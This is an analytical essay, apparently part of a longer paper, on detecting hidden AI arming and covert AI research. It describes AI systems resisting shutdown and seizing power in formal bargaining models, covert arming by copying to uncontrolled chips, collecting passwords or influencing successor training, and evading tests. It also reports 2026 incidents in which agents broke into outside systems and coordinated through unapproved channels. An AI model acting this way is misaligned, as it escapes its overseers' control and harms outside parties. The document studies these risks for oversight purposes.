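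METR's data included three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express. When METR published its report on 5 November, the oldest had existed for at least three months. This lag doesn't measure how much better the internal models were, or show that developers intended to hide them, since they may want to test a model before selling it. But if the pace of progress has doubled, a three-month lag covers as much improvement as a six-month lag did before.

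Outsiders who looked only at released models had much weaker evidence of a speed-up. The think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are compatible with steady progress apart from a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9, so Anthropic had already disclosed part of the change. Many specialists were still surprised. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

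Developers can also leave a misleading impression without publishing anything false. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

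### Searching for secret research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check that nobody is doing AI research forbidden by an international agreement. Eight are for finding or discouraging covert projects, twelve for monitoring known developers, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

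Small experiments are the hardest to find. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. That is less than a tenth of the computing power of the smallest data centre compared earlier, which needed only ordinary air-conditioning. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small in the world.

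Scher therefore puts most hope for finding covert projects in whistleblowers and traditional intelligence. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so spies could start with a manageable list.

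Automation weakens this approach by reducing the number of people who know the secret. If a project has 200 staff and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 87 percent. With 20 staff, it is 18 percent. Even 87 percent is slightly below the 90 percent needed for deterrence in the basic numerical example.

Inspectors would have better tools at known companies. AI systems could read all the research code and report only signs of forbidden work, so human inspectors would not see commercial secrets. Similar programs could check what a company's AI agents were thinking about and writing. But inspectors would need to be sure that they were checking the right code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the checking system.

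A covert project may be most exposed when it tries to use its discoveries. It could develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but might need a large, monitored data centre to train a powerful model with it. Inspectors could examine the code of every large training run there and ask about any method they did not recognize. They would miss a project that had enough hidden chips to do the final training in secret too.

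Testing finished models for unexplained improvements is less reliable. Inspectors need access to the model, and researchers cannot yet accurately predict how much a model should improve when its developer adds chips or data. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. An unexpectedly good score could justify further investigation, but would not prove that anyone had broken the rules.

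Scher informally estimates that making such research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. That might be true of universities and law-abiding companies, but it is little guide to a state's own secret project, because the state would not prosecute researchers it hired. Inspectors could demand access at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but no country has ever used that right.

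### Evaluators inside the companies

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic repeated its plan to let several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. METR's assessment, a separate project that began earlier, shows what such arrangements can achieve.

Greater access made METR's findings more informative. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small survey of staff. By autumn, METR could itself examine training data and the scores of unreleased models.

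The public saw much less, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, so readers knew what they were taking on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster.

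His reason is close to the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where inspections that reassure a rival may also help it attack. Evidence about AI research that is detailed enough to convince a rival may similarly help it catch up. An evaluator's summary avoids this, but only for readers who trust the evaluator. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. This arrangement may satisfy American readers, but the Chinese government would have to accept the word of a Californian organisation that works with the permission of the company it is assessing.

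Disclosure would depend less on companies' goodwill if the law required it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent state laws already require developers to describe their safety practices publicly, and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. IFP wants Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, as well as incident reports and whistleblower protection. But a description of safety practices need not reveal how capable the newest internal model is. Such laws also apply only in the country that passes them, so American rules would let Beijing learn about American projects without helping Washington learn about Chinese ones. A government running a secret project could also exempt it from them.

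### Whether chips still set the limit

If better AI always required many more chips, a rival could work out an upper limit on hidden progress by counting chips. Chips probably matter even when the ideas come from AI. Scher reports that many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. A project with a few hidden chips might have many promising ideas but no way to find out which would work in large training runs.

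Waiting for experiments can also cancel much of the gain from faster researchers. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for results. AI that made the first half 12 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but by the same arithmetic they could be consistent with research as a whole going about twice as fast.

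People can also slow AI research. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. That delay would disappear if the agents no longer needed supervision, but experiments would still need chips.

The case for faster hidden progress starts from the large role software already plays. In his 2023 talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He thought that AI able to do all AI research might speed up software progress tenfold, unless diminishing returns or other bottlenecks prevented it. AI could get around a shortage of chips by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones.

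METR's findings give this argument some support. METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If software and compute had each driven half of earlier progress, and compute kept growing as before, the rate of software progress would have had to triple for the overall rate to double. METR also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

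This does not show that a developer could do the same with few chips. Anthropic already had a huge supply of them, and its AI agents needed chips too. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. A secret site with a few hundred chips could not run research on this scale. The evidence therefore supports hidden acceleration at a large, known developer much better than it supports a small secret project overtaking everyone else. IFP also thinks even full automation might only keep progress at its current pace, for instance if developers ran short of useful data.

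### What a rival would see

A rival watching an American company in 2026 would have seen a slow build-up. It could follow new data centres, released models and the company's own statements, though the newest models stayed hidden for at least a few months. Much of this information was available because companies had commercial reasons to share it. They wanted customers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. If a company or its government decided to keep the best models private, a rival could still see the data centres but would lose the most useful evidence.

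The warning a rival gets depends on the speed of progress as well as the lag. Suppose a rival would feel threatened by a model that would take two years to reach at the old rate of progress. It notices a speed-up only when it sees the first model that benefited from it, three months after the speed-up began.

| Speed of progress compared with the old rate | Time until the threatening model exists | Time left when the rival notices |
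|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | no speed-up to notice |
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 2.4 months | none |

If AI research speeds up to twice its old rate, the rival still has time to negotiate or prepare a response. At ten times the old rate, the threatening model arrives before the rival sees the first sign of the speed-up, even though the lag before that sign appears is the same. Perfect knowledge of the other side's chips would not prevent this late surprise, which is what makes hidden arming dangerous.

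A small covert project might give no sign while it was only testing ideas. Its discoveries would threaten a rival much less until somebody used them on many more chips, which is when the rival would have its best chance of noticing. That chance would be smaller if the extra chips were in a commercial data centre that the rival could see but not inspect.

The rival could also wrongly conclude that a breakthrough had happened. A company seeking investors has a reason to exaggerate how capable its internal AI is, although a state preparing a secret bid for power would have a reason to play its AI down. A government that had once detected a breakthrough too late, and now assumed the worst about hidden models, might take a company's boast as evidence of a decisive lead. It could then sabotage a developer whose internal models were only a few months ahead of its public ones.

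## When one of the parties is an AI system

In the cases so far, people decided whether to arm and whether to attack, and AI was what they were building. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks what would happen if AI systems were a party to the conflict. He applies Fearon's bargaining model to systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can plan around what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems could do little harm, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain with people.

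Goldstein thinks war is relatively likely in this middle range, because the two sides would struggle to agree on who would win and to trust each other's promises.

### Judging who would win

An AI system's capability is hard to measure, and its chance of winning a war is even harder to estimate. Benchmarks do not measure how well a system would perform in a war. Most of the fighting might take place in computer networks, where there is little history to learn from, and biological and chemical weapons would not affect software. Developers also cannot fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations.

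Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone need not cause war, because two equally uncertain sides could still agree on the odds. He therefore adds reasons why they might disagree: AI systems may interpret evidence differently from people, people may assume that machines will always obey, and each side may bluff.

The disagreement has to be large compared with the damage from war. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, no division satisfies both sides when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the total must exceed 1.25, as it does if people put their chances at 90 percent and the AI system puts its own at 40 percent. If war destroys half, the total would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. Overconfidence alone therefore cannot explain a war that both sides expect to be that destructive.

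When one party is an AI system, the uncertainty is mostly about a hidden type, since the system already has a certain level of strength but nobody knows what it is. A developer can copy the system and test the copy thousands of times, which is impossible with a foreign army. This testing would help less if the system recognised the tests and held back.

### Who makes the AI system stronger?

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly. The first is scaling laws, statistical patterns in which more data and compute predictably improve a model's accuracy. The second is emergent capabilities, skills that appear suddenly as models grow. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research.

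Scaling laws are the weakest of these reasons. They predict accuracy, not military success, and two sides can bargain most easily around steady, predictable growth. Goldstein notes that sudden jumps are more dangerous, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers may show a sudden jump even if the system has been improving steadily.

In the basic model, the target decides to arm. When AI systems improve through larger training runs, people make that decision and pay for it. If humanity acted as one, it could stop strengthening its potential rival. But each developer gains from its own next model while everyone shares the danger. Goldstein's proposal to cap growth in AI capabilities would therefore depend on agreements between people, which would face the same problem of detecting cheating as any other pause.

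To arm secretly, an AI system would have to make the investment itself. It might copy itself to chips its developer does not control, collect passwords for later use, or secretly influence the training of its successor. Influence on training would be especially hard to notice if AI agents were already doing much of the training work on their developer's instructions.

### Promises between people and machines

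An AI system that expected to become stronger could not easily promise to keep today's bargain. Goldstein adds that some bargains would themselves shift power. A system becomes stronger if people let it improve itself, and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat. But under Powell's condition, a shift smaller than the losses from fighting need not cause war, so limits on self-improvement could still keep the peace. An off-switch is harder to compromise on because it either works or does not.

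People would also have trouble making binding promises. A developer might promise to leave a system running, but its next chief executive or its government could break the promise. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that both sides would lose valuable trade if they fought. More radically, he suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic politics or a territory of their own.

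In one respect, it might be easier for an AI system than for a state to make a believable promise. Developers can retrain a model to change its aims, which nobody can do to a foreign government. If they could train it to keep its promises, and check that they had succeeded, the commitment problem would be much smaller on the AI side. So far, developers understand their models too poorly to check this reliably.

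Goldstein also expects a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies can often hold back from attacking each other's cities or mistreating prisoners because each has cities and soldiers to protect. AI systems may have nothing equivalent to protect. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the other side is at least 50 percent likely to show it too. But if both sides expected total war, they would also expect a higher cost of preventive war, C, and would have more reason not to start one.

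### Aims, and being switched off

The whole argument assumes that AI systems have goals that conflict with people's. To support this, Goldstein points out that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals and that training is an imprecise way to choose those goals. He cites lists of almost 100 documented cases of AI systems behaving in ways their designers did not intend. He also argues that more power would help a system achieve almost any goal.

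This evidence shows that AI systems can pursue goals and that training can go wrong, but bargaining also requires a party whose preferences last from one task to the next. Without such preferences, an offer of future benefits is worth nothing to it. One of Goldstein's examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016. Microsoft had nothing to offer Tay in return for better behaviour. Today's agents pursue aims within a task, but those aims come largely from their instructions. Goldstein's argument is therefore best read as a conditional one about future systems.

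Shutting down a system is also unlike war, which Goldstein defines as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict. A company that stops a program on its own servers loses some work and revenue. With E at 0.5 and C at only 0.005, a developer should shut a system down if it thinks the chance of hidden arming is above 1 percent. In the basic model with p at 0.6 and k at 0.05, such a system would arm only about 2.5 percent of the time, and about 97 percent of shutdowns would be mistaken. Most of these mistakes would do little harm, since the developer could keep the files and restart the system later.

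The bargaining range is also narrow when conflict would cause only small losses. The comparison with war becomes more realistic if hospitals and power grids depend on the system, or if it has copies that its developer cannot reach. Shutting it down would then cause serious losses and might fail.

### The trust-or-pre-empt game

Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI system that can accept human control or seize power. Under human control, it receives a reward of 1 each period but faces a probability h each period of permanent shutdown. If it seizes power, it loses F once and receives no reward that period, then receives 1 in every later period with no risk of shutdown. With discount factor δ, staying under control is worth 1/[1 − δ(1 − h)] and a takeover is worth δ/(1 − δ) − F.

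| Discount factor (δ) | Chance of shutdown per period (h) | Value of staying under control | Value of takeover before its cost | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | never pays |

A patient system would therefore accept very large losses to remove even a small risk of shutdown. Saklakov represents an aligned system, one whose goals fit with people's, by making F so large that a takeover is never worthwhile.

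People then choose whether to trust the system or shut it down pre-emptively, while the system chooses whether to co-operate or fight. Trust cannot last if the system would gain from a takeover, because people expect a betrayal and shut it down first. If a takeover would leave the system worse off, trust and co-operation can be an equilibrium. Saklakov also rules out peace when the system is indifferent, but this claim is too strong, because an indifferent system has no reason to stop co-operating.

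A more serious weakness is that the game treats the system's motive for fighting as fixed, although it depends on what people do. In this model, the only benefit of a takeover is protection from shutdown. If people would never shut the system down, staying under control would be worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, while a takeover would be worth at most 99, so even a selfish system would co-operate. If a takeover reduced the system's payoff by 10, the system would co-operate as long as the chance of shutdown stayed below about 0.12 percent per period. People could in principle have peace by promising not to use the off-switch, but they would struggle to make the promise believable. The result would also change if the system wanted power for some other reason, such as gaining more resources.

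Saklakov's game differs from hidden arming because the AI system's capability is fixed and its takeover always succeeds, so the system makes no investment that people could detect. In the formal result, each side also knows the other's incentives. In the discussion, however, Saklakov warns that people might shut down an aligned system because they wrongly suspect its intentions. Those people are uncertain about a hidden type, as in Patell and Guest's model.

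The two kinds of doubt require different evidence. Developers need to examine a system's goals to learn what it would do with power, but they can look for unexplained copies, network connections or use of chips to learn whether it is secretly acquiring power. If hostile systems could do little harm without first acquiring more power, good detection could protect people who remained unsure about the systems' goals. It would not protect them in Saklakov's game, where the system can already take over.

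### Agents that act for different owners

AI systems can come into conflict without any of them turning against its owner. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to co-operate. In collusion, agents co-operate when people want them to compete, as when trading programs keep prices high. The causes it lists include private information and the difficulty of making believable commitments, the two main problems in Fearon's theory.

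Hammond and colleagues point out that making each agent faithful to its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests differ. Two perfectly obedient agents of hostile governments would inherit the governments' dispute. They could also inherit the problem of hidden arming, though the arming might be somewhat easier or harder for a rival to detect.

Copying mostly makes detection harder. Training a leading model is expensive, but an owner with enough spare chips could then add thousands of copies without a new training run. Copies may also keep secrets better than people. In the earlier example, a secret project with 200 staff had an 87 percent chance of exposure. With 200 copies of one agent that all made the same choice, the chance would be 1 percent. But a rival that buys or steals a copy can study it to learn how the others are likely to behave.

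If AI speeds up arming, a rival has less time to respond. Inspectors who make one discovery a month on average have a 95 percent chance of finding a project that takes three months, but only about a 10 percent chance if it takes three days. If AI also made the inspectors 30 times as fast, the chance would return to 95 percent. Detection therefore becomes less likely only if AI speeds up arming more than it speeds up monitoring.

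A rival might also inspect an agent's code, or run the agent in simulation to see what it would do. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency among the research directions for building trust. Inspection could expose instructions to arm in secret, which would raise the probability of detection. But the rival would need proof that the agent it inspected was the one in use, and what the rival learned might help it win a conflict.

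Inspectable code would also let an agent make binding commitments, whose effect depends on which side makes them. If the target could prove that its agents would never arm, the deterrer would have no reason to attack. Suppose instead that the deterrer publishes a program that attacks slightly more than 75 percent of the time when it finds no evidence. With p at 0.6 and the usual values, arming is no longer worthwhile, so the target stays unarmed. The deterrer's average loss falls from 0.1 to about 0.075, which makes the program worth adopting, but every attack now hits a target that has not armed. A program could follow these probabilities exactly, but it is hard to imagine a government doing so. Hammond and colleagues list limits on commitment power as another research direction, alongside the danger that agents will use commitments for threats and extortion.

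### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put language models in the position of a leader deciding whether to attack. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played games between the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

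At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, but only one was deliberate. In the other two, a rule that simulates accidents turned a smaller nuclear action into a full attack. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions.

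These results are weaker evidence of how AI systems would behave in a real crisis than they appear to be. The rules award territory to the side that escalates further, so a side that conceded would usually lose territory. Some scenarios also push the models towards violence. In one, the models are told that the enemy may be about to launch a nuclear attack and that the side that strikes first will probably survive. The only deliberate all-out attack, made by Gemini, came in that scenario.

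The models' restraint also depended heavily on the situation. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, in which it escalated much further. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. The change still suggests that a rival should be cautious about inferring an AI system's type from its past restraint. In two games, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack.

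In some games, the models were told that one state was rising and the other declining. Payne reports that arguments for acting before the balance shifted appeared in all of these games. But the models received an assessment of both sides' forces every turn, and none of the listed options let them build new forces. The games therefore contained preventive reasoning but no hidden arming.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each of up to ten periods, every player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking while the other does nothing, peace, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models each played 20 games of each of four versions, for 320 games in all. The table shows how often the games ended in war.

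| Model | Basic game | Three players | Players know there are ten periods | Players can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81% | 100% | 42.5% |

The differences between models are as striking as those between versions. In the basic game, Sonnet never attacked, while GPT-5 games almost always ended in war. An AI deterrer's behaviour might therefore depend greatly on which model its owner chose.

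The universal war in the third version follows a textbook argument. In the last period, a player has nothing to lose by attacking, so each player should attack in the period before, and so on back to the first. This argument appeared in several models' responses. Tingley's human volunteers followed the theory much more loosely. Models trained on a great deal of game theory may act as a theory predicts because they learned it in training, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how governments would act. It is more relevant to what AI advisers might recommend.

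Neither Payne nor Chupilkin varied the visibility of arming. Chupilkin names private information and changing capabilities among the features his game leaves out. A test of hidden arming would have to add secret, delayed investment, which the experiments with people also lack. Researchers could run thousands of such games cheaply. They could present the problem without the familiar language of war and deterrence to reduce the chance that the models were reproducing a known result.

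### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, developers and evaluators reported several cases in which AI agents acted without authorisation. OpenAI and METR reported that agents in a security test broke into another company's systems and coordinated through an unapproved channel. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

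Goldstein considers the objection that AI systems could not act together without a government of their own. The agents in OpenAI's test co-ordinated without one. But METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, an aim within the task they had been given, so these incidents are not examples of hidden arming.

Evidence that agents were investing in power for a later conflict would be different, such as agents keeping their access after the task ended, hiding copies of themselves, or accumulating more computing power than the task required. An agent could also later use access it gained for a harmless reason, so a developer that discovers a break-in may know exactly what the agent did and still be unsure what danger the agent poses.
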